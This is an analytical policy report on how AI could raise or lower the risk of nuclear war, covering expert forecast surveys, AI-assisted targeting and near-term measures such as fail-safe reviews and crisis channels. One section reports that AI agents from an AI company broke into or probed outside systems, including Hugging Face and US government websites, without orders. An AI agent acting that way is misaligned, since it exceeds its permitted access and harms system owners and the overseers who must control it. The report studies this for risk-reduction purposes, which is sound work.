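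The strike on the school in Minab is not clear evidence of an AI failure. American intelligence maps did not show that the building, once part of a military base, had become a school. Officials told the New York Times that human error was a more likely cause than new technology, and Klare considers AI's role unclear. Faster targeting could still lead to more strikes with this kind of error. In May 1999, American bombers hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three people after intelligence officers misidentified the building. The Chinese government did not accept that it was an accident. Beijing would be even less likely to believe that a strike on a nuclear command post was accidental.

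The war with Iran is weak evidence of how leaders would behave against a nuclear-armed enemy. Iran had no nuclear weapons, and the attackers killed its supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, on the first day. A similar strike on North Korea could trigger the nuclear retaliation that its 2022 law requires. American leaders would have strong reasons to choose targets more cautiously in a war with China, even if their software could generate thousands of them.

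Fast targeting also failed to disarm Iran. In July the American commander reportedly told Washington that his forces had struck most of the targets on their list, yet Iran was still attacking American forces in late November. This is some evidence that AI will not soon let one country quickly find and destroy all of another's missiles. But foreign leaders may pay more attention to the first 24 hours of the war than to the nine months that followed.

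### When an AI agent breaks in without orders

In 2026 several AI companies disclosed that their agents had entered, or tried to enter, outside computer systems without permission. An agent is an AI program that pursues a goal by taking many actions on its own. In July, OpenAI's agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called the attack the most severe event OpenAI had found. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's systems carried out unexpected activity on US govt websites* also reports a June breach of an Australian government health website.

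On 25 September OpenAI disclosed that its agents had behaved inappropriately on the websites of the US Securities and Exchange Commission and the US Census Bureau. The company found no evidence that they had obtained non-public information. The research group Transluce reported that agents apparently from OpenAI had also tried and failed to hack an Education Department website, according to ABC News' *OpenAI says its models engaged with US government websites* (2026).

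Transluce also found suspicious agent activity on websites associated with the US Navy, but could not establish that OpenAI's agents were responsible (Gulf News' *OpenAI's AI agents crossed the line on US government websites*). Investigators thus had trouble identifying the source in peacetime, on websites in their own country. These disclosures do not describe a break-in to a classified military network.

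Identifying the source would be much harder in a crisis. Suppose Chinese officers discover an intruder in an NC3 network during a confrontation over Taiwan and trace it to servers used by an American AI company. The intruder might be an AI agent acting without orders, under the direction of an American agency, or for a third country that had hired or stolen access to it. Investigators could compare its methods with earlier intrusions and examine what it looked for. An agent that had strayed from a research task might ignore the systems a saboteur would want to disable, but a spy might also leave them undamaged.

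The company's records of the agent's instructions would be the best evidence, but they might come too late. OpenAI told American agencies about some of their incidents only weeks after they happened, and Altman acknowledged that the company had not disclosed some as quickly as it would have liked. China would also have little reason to trust the records. CSIS reports that OpenAI, Google and SpaceX have agreed to provide technology for the Pentagon's classified networks, so the intruder could belong to an American military supplier. And a government that had ordered the break-in would have an incentive to blame an agent that had escaped control.

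International law would only partly settle whether Washington was responsible. Under the International Law Commission's 2001 articles on state responsibility, a government is responsible for the conduct of private actors it instructs, directs or controls. An AI agent that ignored its company's instructions would not obviously meet that test, although China could still blame Washington for failing to prevent the intrusion.

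American agencies have started to treat these cases separately. Voluntary practices published on 16 October 2026 define a "control incident" as a significant breach of an agent's limits that neither its operator nor an adversary directed, according to Eurasia Review's *The Next AI Incident May Have No Hacker*. Clear records would help investigators tell such incidents from espionage. But the records would not by themselves convince a rival that no one directed the breach, even if an American official could quickly explain it through the AI-incident channel that the United States and China announced in September.

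### Why escalation might not follow

Governments often respond to cyberattacks slowly and without military force. In February 2022, hackers disrupted the Viasat satellite network just before Russia invaded Ukraine. Wan notes that the European Union, Britain and the United States attributed the attack to Moscow only in May. The attack cut off users in NATO countries, but NATO did not retaliate with force. Iran did not start a war over Stuxnet either. In a 2019 study, Sarah Kreps and Jacquelyn Schneider found that Americans were less willing to escalate after a cyberattack than after a physical attack with the same effects.

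One exception came in May 2019, when Israel bombed a building in Gaza that it said Hamas hackers were using, although the two sides were already exchanging fire. The peaceful record also comes mostly from operations against civilian networks or countries without nuclear weapons, so it is weaker evidence of what would follow an attack on a nuclear power's command system during a war, when leaders already expect something worse.

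In *Are dual-capable weapon systems destabilizing?*, Kroenig and Massa argue that a threatened government has better options than using its nuclear weapons before it loses them. It can disperse its forces, respond with conventional weapons or threaten retaliation. They also point out that countries have often used dual-capable weapons, and attacked those of others, without causing nuclear war. Entanglement may even deter attacks, because leaders might decide that shared systems are too dangerous to hit.

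Past restraint is reassuring but does not rule out a substantial risk. If 20 comparable attacks had led to no nuclear use, the chance per attack could still be as high as 14%. At that rate, 20 attacks would pass without nuclear use about 5% of the time (0.86²⁰). Ukraine's attacks on Russian bombers and radars are also imperfect precedents for US attacks on Chinese radars, because the United States could follow its attacks with a nuclear strike and Ukraine could not.

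Leaders can slow down most easily when no missile is in flight. An attack on a satellite network does not by itself create a deadline, and a country with nuclear-armed submarines at sea can wait days to find out who was responsible. During the Cuban missile crisis in 1962, President Kennedy used the time he had to reject some of the most dangerous early proposals. Pakistan and North Korea have fewer weapons they can count on to survive an attack, so their leaders may feel they cannot risk waiting, even after an attack not aimed at their nuclear forces.

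## How likely nuclear war is and how much AI might add

Nuclear war has been too rare for anyone to calculate its probability from the historical record, so researchers ask people to estimate it. The largest survey of specialists, *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?* (Williams, Karger and colleagues, 2024), collected forecasts from 110 experts on nuclear weapons and 41 superforecasters, who had unusually accurate records in earlier forecasting tournaments. The Forecasting Research Institute and the Open Nuclear Network ran the survey and published it in October 2024.

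The main question was how likely a nuclear catastrophe is by 2045, meaning one or more nuclear incidents that kill more than 10 million people within five years. A strike on a battlefield or a small city would not count. The median expert put the chance at 5% and the median superforecaster at 1%. In a separate sample of 401 members of the American public, the median was 10%.

Forecasts varied widely around the medians. The middle half of the experts ranged from 1% to 18.5%, and the middle half of the superforecasters from 0.15% to 2.3%. People with high forecasts pointed to current conflicts, new military technology and the decline of arms control. Those with low forecasts argued that deterrence has worked since 1945, and that killing 10 million people would take a large nuclear exchange aimed at major cities. Experts and superforecasters both thought a war between Russia and NATO was the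 most likely cause, and divided the rest of the risk fairly evenly among the world's other nuclear rivalries.

### Events that would change the forecasts

Williams and colleagues also asked how likely various events were to happen before 2030, and how much each would change the forecast of a catastrophe by 2045. In the table, "war" means more than 500 deaths in fighting between the two sides in one calendar year. All figures are medians.

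| Event before 2030 | Chance, experts | Chance, superforecasters | Risk multiplied by, experts | Risk multiplied by, superforecasters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| War between Russia and the United States | 5% | 1.8% | 3.1 | 2.8 |
| War between Russia and another NATO country | 10% | 5.5% | 3 | 1.9 |
| Chinese invasion of Taiwan | 25% | 19% | 2.3 | 1.9 |
| War between China and the United States | 10% | 6% | 1.8 | 2 |
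| War between North Korea and the United States | 4% | 2% | 1.7 | 2 |
| War between North and South Korea | 8% | 3.3% | 1.6 | 1.4 |
| War between India and Pakistan | 20% | 6.5% | 1.4 | 1 |
| A non-state group acquires nuclear weapons | 1% | 0.3% | 2 | 1.8 |
| Iran acquires nuclear weapons | 25% | 30% | 1.5 | 1.2 |
| Another new state acquires them | 1% | 5% | 1.3 | 1.2 |

After a deliberate nuclear detonation other than a test, the median expert would multiply their forecast by 4 and the median superforecaster by 6.7. Both would triple their forecasts if a state launched because it wrongly believed it was under attack. The median expert gave such a launch a 1.3% chance before 2030, and the median superforecaster 0.1%. Participants were more divided about an accidental explosion that no leader had ordered. About 15% would lower their forecasts after one, because the shock might push governments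 to make their weapons safer.

Learning that ballistic missile submarines had become easier to detect would not change the median forecast. This is weaker evidence than it seems against the fear that AI will undermine deterrence by finding submarines, because the median can stay the same even when a large minority expects a change. If 45 people out of 100 thought easier detection would double the risk and the other 55 thought it would change nothing, the median would still be no change. Many participants did expect some effect, though they disagreed about its direction. Participants linked greater entanglement of nuclear and conventional forces to a small rise in risk.

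The multipliers do not measure how much each event would itself raise the risk. Someone who learned that China had invaded Taiwan would also infer that US-China relations had probably collapsed, and might raise their forecast for that reason too.

### What six policies might achieve

Williams and colleagues told participants to count only the effects that a policy itself would cause. They also asked how likely governments were to adopt each policy if they had to decide within about three years, and how likely if a non-profit group had $500 million to promote it.

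| Policy | Cut in risk, experts | Cut in risk, superforecasters | Chance of adoption without and with $500 million, experts | Chance of adoption without and with $500 million, superforecasters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secure crisis network linking the leaders of all nuclear-armed states | 25% | 15% | 15%, 25% | 10%, 18% |
| Fail-safe reviews, in which each state searches for ways its weapons could be used by mistake | 20% | 10% | 15%, 30% | 7%, 10% |
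| Joint risk assessment and a ban on high-risk AI in NC3 | 20% | 7% | 20%, 30% | 9%, 12% |
| Ratification of the nuclear test ban by all nuclear-armed states | 10% | 5% | 6.5%, 10% | 5%, 7% |
| End of the American president's sole authority to launch | 10% | 3% | 10%, 20% | 4%, 5% |
| Treaty against producing more material for bombs | 9% | 3% | 5%, 6.5% | 5%, 9% |
| All six together | 50% | 42% | Not given | Not given |

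If the six effects were independent, multiplying the experts' medians would give a combined reduction of about 65% (1 − 0.75 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.91). The experts gave a lower answer of 50%, probably because they expected some overlap. For example, a crisis network and a fail-safe review might each stop the same false alarm from starting a war. This is only a rough check, because medians do not multiply exactly.

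Eight percent of the experts and 11% of the superforecasters thought that ending the president's sole authority to launch nuclear weapons would raise the risk of nuclear war, by slowing the American response in a crisis or making the deterrent less credible. The experts with the longest careers expected the policies to reduce the risk less than their younger colleagues did.

### Yearly risk

Converting a forecast for 2045 to a yearly risk makes it easier to compare with other forecasts. If the risk is r in every year, the chance of at least one catastrophe in n years is 1 − (1 − r)ⁿ. The survey took place about 20.5 years before the start of 2045, so the experts' 5% is about 0.25% a year, or one catastrophe in 400 years on average, and the superforecasters' 1% is about 0.05% a year, or one in 2,000 years.

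The conversion assumes that the risk is the same every year, which few participants can have believed. Many of the experts feared a war over Taiwan before 2030. If half of their 5% probability fell in that period, the yearly risk would be about 0.46% until 2030 and 0.17% afterwards.

Earlier forecasts differ partly because they concern different events.

| Forecast | Event | Median | Yearly risk if constant |
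|---|---|---|---|
| 11 nuclear experts, 1997 | Nuclear weapons used in combat within 50 years | 29% | 0.68% |
| 79 security experts, 2005 | A nuclear attack within 10 years | 20% | 2.2% |
| 50 security experts, 2015 | A nuclear conflict deadlier than the Second World War within 25 years | 5% | 0.2% |
| About a dozen nuclear experts, 2022 | Nuclear weapons kill over 10% of humanity by 2100 | 8% | 0.11% |
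| 88 superforecasters, 2022 | The same | 4% | 0.05% |

The 2022 forecasts come from a tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute. Ten percent of humanity is about 800 million people, 80 times the death threshold in the 2024 survey, yet the superforecasters in each study, who were different people, gave almost the same yearly risk. This suggests that forecasts of such small risks depend little on the event being forecast. The 2022 superforecasters put the chance of nuclear weapons causing human extinction by 2100 at 0.074%, and the nuclear experts put it at 0.55%. Much of that disagreement came from doubts about nuclear winter, the cooling that soot from burning cities could cause.

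### What has changed since 2024

Participants in the 2024 survey gave their forecasts between March and August of that year, before New START expired without a replacement, Israel and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites, and AI helped choose thousands of targets in a second war there. Their figures for Iran are probably the most out of date. A smaller group of 25 experts gave a 20% chance that Russia and the United States would agree on a successor to New START, and thought such a deal would cut the risk of catastrophe by 20%. Ten experts on China gave a 45% chance of regular high-level nuclear talks between Washington and Beijing. The promise of talks that Xi, Putin and Trump made in Shenzhen may have improved those odds.

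Nobody appears to have asked the main question again since these events. The Belfer Center's *Risk of large-scale nuclear war* describes a later article that gives the same medians, 5% and 1%, but that article reports the original survey.

*Welcome to 2036* (Aylward, Engelke and colleagues, 2026) reports a newer survey of 447 strategists and forecasters, conducted for the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, in November and December 2025. Only 22% expected anyone to use a nuclear weapon within ten years, and 78% expected no use, up from 52% a year earlier. But 70% expected China to try to take Taiwan by force, up from 50% two years before.

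These figures are shares of respondents, not probabilities. If all 447 had put the chance of nuclear use at 30%, none would have predicted it, and the reported share would have been 0%. Respondents also answered before New START expired and before the 2026 war with Iran. The best-known warning, the Doomsday Clock, is more recent, but no formula converts its seconds to midnight into a chance of war. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *It is now 85 seconds to midnight* criticises the near absence of talks between nuclear rivals in 2025.

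### Why the gap between experts and superforecasters is hard to settle

The historical record is barely enough to distinguish a yearly risk of 0.25% from one of 0.05%. Eighty years without a catastrophe would happen about 82% of the time at the higher rate and 96% of the time at the lower one. Someone who first thought the two rates equally likely would end up only 54% confident in the lower one. Waiting until 2045 would not help much, because both groups consider a peaceful outcome most likely.

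Forecasters in the 2022 tournament disagreed about what to count. Some started from zero because no past event met the definition of a catastrophe, while others counted Hiroshima and Nagasaki as one or two hostile uses in 77 years. One team found that this choice alone could change the estimate tenfold. Near misses such as the Cuban missile crisis add information, but forecasters have to judge how close each came to war.

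Each group has a reasonable claim to be trusted. Superforecasters have proved themselves mostly on questions that resolved within six months, so nobody knows whether their skill extends to 20 years. Experts know more about arsenals and doctrines, but people who already worry about nuclear war may be more likely to make it their career. *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts* (Tetlock et al., 2023) checked forecasts made in 1988 and 1997 about events up to 25 years ahead. Specialists beat generalists at predicting which countries would acquire nuclear weapons, but not at predicting changes to borders. Forecasting nuclear war requires knowledge of both weapons and politics, so these results do not favour either group.

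As another test, Williams and colleagues asked participants to predict the median expert's answers. Superforecasters predicted these better on the main question, and experts did better on events before 2030. The third of experts who were worst at predicting their colleagues' view of a catastrophe gave a median forecast of 25%, compared with 2% for the best third. That is a reason to discount the highest forecasts. But experts who were good at predicting colleagues' answers about events before 2030 tended to give higher forecasts of catastrophe, so the test is inconclusive.

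Forecasts of particular crises differ even more. *Forecasting Nuclear Escalation Risks* (Kwong, Bartoux and Acton, 2025) reports on three workshops in which experts and skilled forecasters estimated how a crisis with 25 deaths might escalate. For one crisis with China, their estimates of the chance of all-out nuclear war differed by twenty orders of magnitude. Small disagreements about each step grow quickly when escalation takes several steps. If each of five steps has a 10% chance, the chance of all five happening is 1 in 100,000, but if each has a 1% chance, it is 1 in 10 billion. Unlike in the larger survey, the estimates did not differ by type of expertise.

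Governments also use forecasts that nobody can check. Kwong and colleagues cite the journalist Bob Woodward's report that in late 2022 American intelligence agencies saw a 50% chance that Putin would order the use of tactical nuclear weapons if Ukraine surrounded his troops in Kherson. Russia withdrew the troops that November before they were surrounded, so the forecast was never tested.

The gap between the two groups matters more for judging the size of the dangers than for ranking them. Both groups thought that a war between Russia and NATO or an invasion of Taiwan would greatly increase the risk, and both preferred the crisis network and fail-safe reviews to the other policies. But the survey relied heavily on Americans and Western Europeans and included very few participants from Russia, China or the Koreas, so their agreement may partly reflect a shared outlook.

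### How AI could add risk through a war over Taiwan

To see how much risk AI might add indirectly, suppose an invasion of Taiwan has a 25% chance of happening and would raise the forecast risk of nuclear war from 5% to 10%. These figures are close to the median expert's. The risk without an invasion must then be 3.33%, because 0.25 × 10% + 0.75 × 3.33% = 5%.

Now suppose that rivalry over AI and Taiwan's chip factories raises the chance of an invasion to 35%. The total risk becomes 0.35 × 10% + 0.65 × 3.33%, or about 5.7%. AI would add about 0.7 percentage points, an increase of 13%. If AI-assisted targeting also raised the risk after an invasion from 10% to 12%, the total would be about 6.4%.

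The superforecasters estimated a 19% chance of invasion and a risk 1.9 times as high if it happens. With those figures, the same 10-point rise in the chance of invasion would lift the total risk only from 1% to about 1.1%. The relative increase is similar, but the absolute increase is far smaller because the starting risk is lower.

The 10-point rise is invented, and no survey supports it. The calculation assumes that the invasion causes the whole difference between 10% and 3.33%, although part of that difference probably reflects the bad relations that an invasion would reveal. AI could also reduce the chance of war, for instance if better intelligence convinced Beijing that an invasion would fail.

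### Why nobody has isolated AI's share

The closest thing to an estimate of how much AI might add is the forecast for limits on AI in nuclear command, control and communications (NC3). The median expert thought such limits would cut the risk of catastrophe by 20%, which suggests that the experts already saw AI in NC3 as a substantial danger. A 20% cut to a 5% risk would be one percentage point, but the median absolute reduction was half a point among experts and 0.04 points among superforecasters.

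These figures are a poor measure of the total risk AI might add. The policy would bind only five of the nine nuclear-armed states and would not address AI in conventional war or a rival's fear of losing the AI race. Some of the benefit might come from the joint work on risk rather than the ban. Experts also expected each of the six policies to cut risk by 9 to 25%, so some may have given a round number to any policy that sounded sensible.

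Other forecasts cover only part of the question. *Forecasting the AI and Nuclear Landscape* (Wehsener, Walker and colleagues, 2022) reported a 20% chance that the United States would put neural networks, the technology behind modern AI, into NC3 by 2028 and that the public would know by 2038. The figure for China was 15%. One forecaster thought China was more likely than the United States to do it (70% against 60%) but much less likely to be found out. These figures do not measure how much danger would follow.

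The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI and the Future of National Security* reports more recent opinions from 111 American security professionals, surveyed between April and July 2026. Of these, 54% expected AI to raise the risk of escalation between the United States and China, and 76% expected it to affect nuclear deterrence or strategic stability. Half were concerned about integrating AI into NC3, while 21% viewed it positively. These percentages don't measure how much risk respondents expected AI to add.

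To estimate how much AI adds to the risk of nuclear war, forecasters would have to compare the world as it is with one in which AI had stopped improving, and agree on when it stopped. They would need to know what AI already does inside secret command systems and subtract any risk it removes by preventing false alarms. They would also have to avoid counting the same war twice, since AI could both help cause a conflict over Taiwan and make a mistaken launch more likely once the conflict began.

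A future survey could at least ask participants to estimate the risk of nuclear catastrophe under both slow and fast AI progress. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* made this comparison for deadly AI-related catastrophes of every kind. The median expert's forecast for 2050 rose from 1% with slow progress to 5% with rapid progress. Participants said faster progress would leave society less time to adapt. Nobody has published the same comparison for nuclear war.

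## Measures that could lower the risk within a few years

Many of the available steps would make nuclear war less likely whatever its cause, so governments can act before they know how much risk AI adds. They need a way to choose among these steps, since some take weeks and others take a decade.

### Four tests for a measure

A measure is worthwhile in the near term if it does well on most of these tests:

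1. Time: how soon after the decision would it start to lower the risk?
2. Consent: which governments would have to agree?
3. Route: which would it make less likely: deliberate first use, preemption, inadvertent escalation, or an accident or false alarm?
4. Fast AI: would it still help if AI advanced much faster than governments expect?

A small reduction in risk that takes effect soon can do more good than a larger one that takes years to achieve. If the yearly risk of a nuclear catastrophe is r, a measure that cuts it by a share k after t years lowers the total risk over T years by roughly r × k × (T − t). The median expert forecast implies a yearly risk of 0.25%. At that rate, a modest change that cut the risk by a hypothetical 10% after one year would lower the ten-year total by about 0.23 percentage points, while a treaty that cut it by a hypothetical 30% after nine years would lower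 the total by about 0.08 points.

A measure is less likely to be adopted if it needs the consent of several governments. If three governments each have an even chance of accepting a proposal and decide independently, all three accept it one time in eight. In practice, governments watch each other, so the odds improve if one acceptance encourages the next and worsen if each waits for the others.

The route test identifies measures that block one path to war but open another, as when a state protects its missiles by planning to launch them sooner. The test about fast AI identifies measures that depend on today's technology, such as a hiding place that better sensors could search.

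### Fail-safe reviews that cover AI

In a fail-safe review, a nuclear-armed state systematically searches for ways its weapons could be used by accident, by mistake or without authority. The United States held one in the early 1990s, when Defense Secretary Dick Cheney appointed an outside panel under former UN ambassador Jeane Kirkpatrick. The Navy later fitted its missile submarines with locks that a crew can open only with a code from outside the boat, reportedly on the panel's advice. Congress ordered a new review in December 2021, but little about its findings is public.

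Isabelle Williams argues in the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* that every nuclear-armed state needs a fail-safe review designed to address AI. Earlier reviews could assume that systems behave largely as designed, that human judgement stays central and that engineers can test a technology adequately before using it. Williams thinks AI may invalidate all three assumptions. She also wants reviewers to look beyond NC3, because AI used for intelligence analysis, cyber operations and targeting can change what leaders believe about a threat before any warning reaches them.

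Past failures suggest that the reviewers should list every program whose output can reach a warning crew or a president, and check whether satellite and radar data pass through the same software. They could also test the system on recordings of the false alarms of 1979, 1980 and 1983. To measure automation bias instead of guessing at it, they could give officers wrong advice in unannounced drills and count how often the officers accept it. If officers accept wrong advice 10% of the time, the chance of never seeing it happen is about 35% in ten drills (0.9¹⁰) and 4% in 30.

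The two American reviews came about thirty years apart, while a commercial supplier may release a new AI model every few months. A government could deal with this by using only the approved version until it has repeated the drills with a new one. Finding qualified reviewers may be harder. Williams notes that the people who build the most advanced AI generally do not understand nuclear operations, and that many nuclear officials do not understand the AI.

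A review can prevent an accident without reassuring anyone. Critics can also rightly object that a government would be assessing itself in secret, so a rival would learn nothing from the result. But a review needs no other state's consent and could produce its first fixes within a year or two. The experts in the 2024 survey ranked it just behind a crisis network.

### Postures that give leaders more time

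A government can give its leaders more time to decide without scrapping any weapons. It can change its plans so that nobody may order retaliation until nuclear explosions have confirmed an attack. Or it can de-alert its weapons, which means changing the equipment so that a launch takes hours or days, for instance by storing warheads away from missiles.

The best precedent is the 1991 reduction in nuclear alert levels, which the United States and the Soviet Union made in about a week without waiting for a treaty. On 27 September, worried about the safety of Soviet weapons after that August's failed coup, President George H. W. Bush announced that American bombers would come off alert, along with 450 older missiles that were due to retire anyway. The bombers stood down the next day. On 5 October, Mikhail Gorbachev responded by taking Soviet bombers and about 500 missiles off alert. In 1994,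 Bill Clinton and Boris Yeltsin agreed to stop aiming missiles at each other's countries, but this was mostly symbolic because crews could restore the old targets within minutes.

Daryl Kimball of the Arms Control Association wants the major nuclear powers to abandon plans for prompt retaliation and agree that the sole purpose of nuclear weapons is to deter nuclear attack. Policy is moving the other way. In 2013 President Obama told the Pentagon to look for ways to rely less on launching under attack, but his successors kept the option, and China seems to be acquiring it.

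A rule against launching nuclear weapons before a nuclear explosion has occurred would do more than better sensors to prevent a nuclear war started by mistake. Under this rule, leaders would almost never launch in response to a false alarm, so the number of false alarms from warning software would hardly matter.

Military planners object that the United States could lose its silo missiles if it waits. Even if it lost all 400, some 720 warheads would survive at sea, assuming eight submarines are out with about 90 warheads each, and they could be used if launch orders still reached the boats. The objection is stronger for Russia, which keeps fewer submarines at sea and relies more on land-based missiles, and for China, whose submarines are noisier. Both countries would have to disperse more of their mobile launchers before they could safely wait.

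De-alerting could lead to a race in a crisis, with each side hurrying to put its warheads back on its missiles because the first to finish would have an advantage. Changing launch plans instead avoids that race, since the missiles stay ready. A rival cannot see the change, and a president could reverse it in a moment, but it still makes the country that adopts it less likely to start a war over a sensor error.

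### Protecting NC3 against cyberattack

Protecting NC3 means cutting its links to other networks, checking the code that suppliers deliver, keeping backup radios that share no software with the main system, and rehearsing with the main system switched off. On 23 October 2010, an American launch centre in Wyoming lost normal contact with 50 nuclear missiles for about 45 minutes, which investigators blamed on a faulty circuit card. Had this happened during a confrontation, officers might have suspected a hacker and would have needed a second, independent link to find out quickly that the missiles were safe.

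Security tests of other American weapons have gone badly. In 2018 the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, reported that two testers had broken into an unnamed weapon system in an hour and taken full control of it within a day. Nuclear networks have some protection because they are old. Until 2019 one still used eight-inch floppy disks, which nobody can reach over the internet. The United States is now replacing much of this equipment, at a cost the Congressional Budget Office put at $79 billion for 2025 to 2034. Modern equipment usually has more connections and far more code.

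AI will help attackers find flaws in that code. The Nuclear Threat Initiative cites a September 2026 report by the AI company Anthropic, with evidence that governments and other groups had tried to use advanced AI for cyber and military operations. Defenders can use the same tools, and they can examine the whole system before an attacker sees any of it. But armed forces fix flaws slowly because they have to test every change to a system that must never fail. Attackers gain an advantage if AI finds flaws in days and the repairs take months.

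For this reason, isolation and simple backups are likely to stay effective longer than a policy of finding and fixing each flaw. They also threaten nobody, and they help whoever leads in AI, because a government that can trust its links to its submarines has less reason to launch early or to delegate launch authority to officers or machines.

### Forces that are harder to destroy

Since the start of the Cold War, states have made their nuclear forces better able to survive an attack. In the 1950s American planners realised that a surprise attack could destroy most of their bombers on the ground. The Air Force responded by keeping some armed bombers in the air at all times, and in November 1960 the first submarine with Polaris nuclear missiles went on patrol. Two of the airborne bombers crashed, near Palomares in Spain in 1966 and near Thule in Greenland in 1968, and scattered radioactive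 material. The United States then ended the flights.

Within weeks or months, a government can order netting, tunnels, decoys, more submarine patrols and more movement by mobile launchers, while new submarines take a decade.

Arms controllers worry that each side will respond to the other's precautions by building more weapons. In 1979, for example, the Carter administration proposed to shuttle 200 large missiles among 4,600 shelters in Utah and Nevada, so that a Soviet attacker would have to hit every shelter to be sure of destroying the missiles. The Soviet Union could have responded by building thousands more warheads. Each missile would also have carried ten warheads accurate enough to threaten Soviet silos. President Reagan cancelled the shelters in 1981, partly because people in the two states opposed them.

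Hiding a launcher under netting does not endanger a rival's silos, whereas adding a missile with several warheads does. But a rival that plans for damage limitation may still respond to the concealment by building more weapons, because its targets have become harder to find. Kimball writes that the United States, China and Russia are all trying to fill what they see as gaps in their deterrents, in part by deploying more strategic weapons.

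The worry is a good reason to prefer decoys and patrols to new warheads, but a weak reason to leave forces vulnerable. A government that expects to lose its missiles in an attack will try to prevent that, and the cheapest alternative to protecting them is to plan to launch them on warning. If AI advances quickly, any one way of hiding forces may stop working, so a state is safer with both land-based launchers and submarines than with twice as many of either.

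### Communication in a crisis

During the Cuban missile crisis, a long letter from Khrushchev offering a settlement took about half a day to reach Kennedy, because people had to translate, encode and decode it. The following summer, the United States and the Soviet Union set up a direct teletype link, the hotline. The hotline proved useful in June 1967, when Israeli forces attacked an American ship, the USS Liberty, during the Six-Day War. President Johnson used it to tell Moscow that the American aircraft then taking off were going to help the ship.

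Johnson's message could persuade because Soviet ships nearby could watch where the aircraft went. A denial alone is much less persuasive. If officials think an alarm has a 1% chance of being real and the rival's leader calls to say that no attack is under way, the call should hardly change their estimate, because an attacker would say the same. The call helps more if the caller adds something officials can check, such as the flight path of a test rocket or the position of a ship.

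Under a September 1971 agreement that is still in force, Washington and Moscow must notify each other at once if their warning systems detect unidentified objects or signs of interference. A 1988 agreement also requires them to announce tests of long-range missiles in advance. China has no equivalent agreement with the United States, though it warned Washington before it fired a missile into the Pacific in September 2024.

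In crises with China, American officials have struggled to get anyone to answer. After an American spy plane and a Chinese fighter collided in April 2001, American diplomats spent hours trying to reach a responsible official. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister refused a call from his American counterpart. Chinese officials have long suspected that better crisis communications would encourage American forces to take more risks near China's coast.

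That attitude may be softening. ABC News reported that the September 2026 summit in Washington produced a promise to speed up work on military crisis communications. At the three-way meeting in Shenzhen in November, Xi himself called for regular high-level meetings, open channels and early consultation on sensitive issues, according to Daily Pakistan's *Xi unites Trump, Putin on Nuclear Risk Talks at Shenzhen Summit*. But the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) notes that the joint statement contained no steps for managing nuclear risks. China and the United States last held formal talks on nuclear arms control in November 2023. Washington ended its strategic dialogue with Moscow after Russia invaded Ukraine.

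A crisis communication channel between governments is cheap and could be ready within months. It would help most with inadvertent escalation, when each side has done something the other might misread, but it can't stop a leader who has decided to attack. It can also give officials a trusted way to check a suspected deepfake.

### The US–China channel for AI incidents

The newest channel between the United States and China concerns AI. On 24 September 2026, China's commerce ministry said the two countries had held their first AI dialogue under their trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication* (2026). (The Biden administration had held separate AI talks with Chinese officials in Geneva in May 2024.) During Xi's state visit that week, the governments agreed to continue the dialogue and to set up a communication channel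 for AI-related incidents, according to Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026). The White House said the dialogue was to meet by November, according to Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026).

Neither government has published a definition of an incident. One investor quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* asked whether the term covers a stolen model, a break-in by AI or a market crash, and who will answer at each end. In the same article, the researcher Christopher LaRoche calls the channel a step in the right direction but says it is unclear how either government would convince the other that an AI agent inside sensitive infrastructure was not a deliberate attack.

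Nuclear risk depends partly on who answers the channel. Scott Bessent, the American treasury secretary, and He Lifeng, a Chinese vice-premier who handles economic policy, lead the dialogue, according to the Taiwanese newspaper United Daily News. If Chinese officers found an American company's AI agent in a nuclear warning network, an explanation might have to pass from economic officials to military commanders on both sides. The channel would be more useful if it linked to the military channels, and if both governments agreed in advance to send the agent's instructions, the times of its actions and a list of the machines it had entered. Chinese investigators could compare this record with their own.

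Bessent said in a speech on 10 November that the dialogue should "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", and the two sides expected to compare methods of testing advanced models before release, according to Business Standard's *US, China must stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation, rivalry* (2026). Trump and Xi discussed AI in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Trump said they had agreed on "joint guardrails", but he gave no details about what these would be or when negotiations would take place, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026).

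The exchange due by November was separate from the leaders' meeting. United Daily News reported that both governments had confirmed 27 November as the date of the exchange, and on 24 November the Chinese outlet Caixin still described it as scheduled for that month. Whether it took place is unconfirmed. Trump and Xi were expected to meet again in December at the G20 summit in Miami, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.

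### Shared rules on human control

Most nuclear-armed governments have already promised some form of human control over launches, but in very different words, so the next step would be a common text. Kimball proposes that the major nuclear-armed states formally commit to effective human control over any decision to use nuclear weapons, preferably in a binding agreement. He also suggests technical talks on automated "firebreaks", which are barriers within command systems that would stop an AI program's output from triggering a step towards nuclear escalation. For example, software could report a suspected attack but have no connection to the system that raises the alert level, so a person would have to pass on the information.

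By the American account, the United States and China came closer to a shared rule in Shenzhen. Bessent told CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions and that AI should not be autonomous "for major military actions". Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) also cites China's state news agency, in whose account Xi spoke only of preventing security risks and keeping AI under human control. If Bessent is right, the understanding is broader than the 2024 Biden–Xi statement, which concerned only nuclear use, but less solid, because it rests on an official's remarks in an interview. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that the governments have not explained which actions count as major or how anyone would monitor compliance.

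No inspector could reliably verify a promise not to automate nuclear launch, but a state would gain little by breaking it secretly. An automatic system can't deter adversaries who don't know it exists, so the main reason to build one in secret would be fear that an attack would kill the leaders before they could retaliate. Better-protected communications would reduce that fear. Governments could also tell each other how many people must approve each step of a launch and which steps no software may take. These descriptions might be false, but writing them could help officials find gaps in their own rules.

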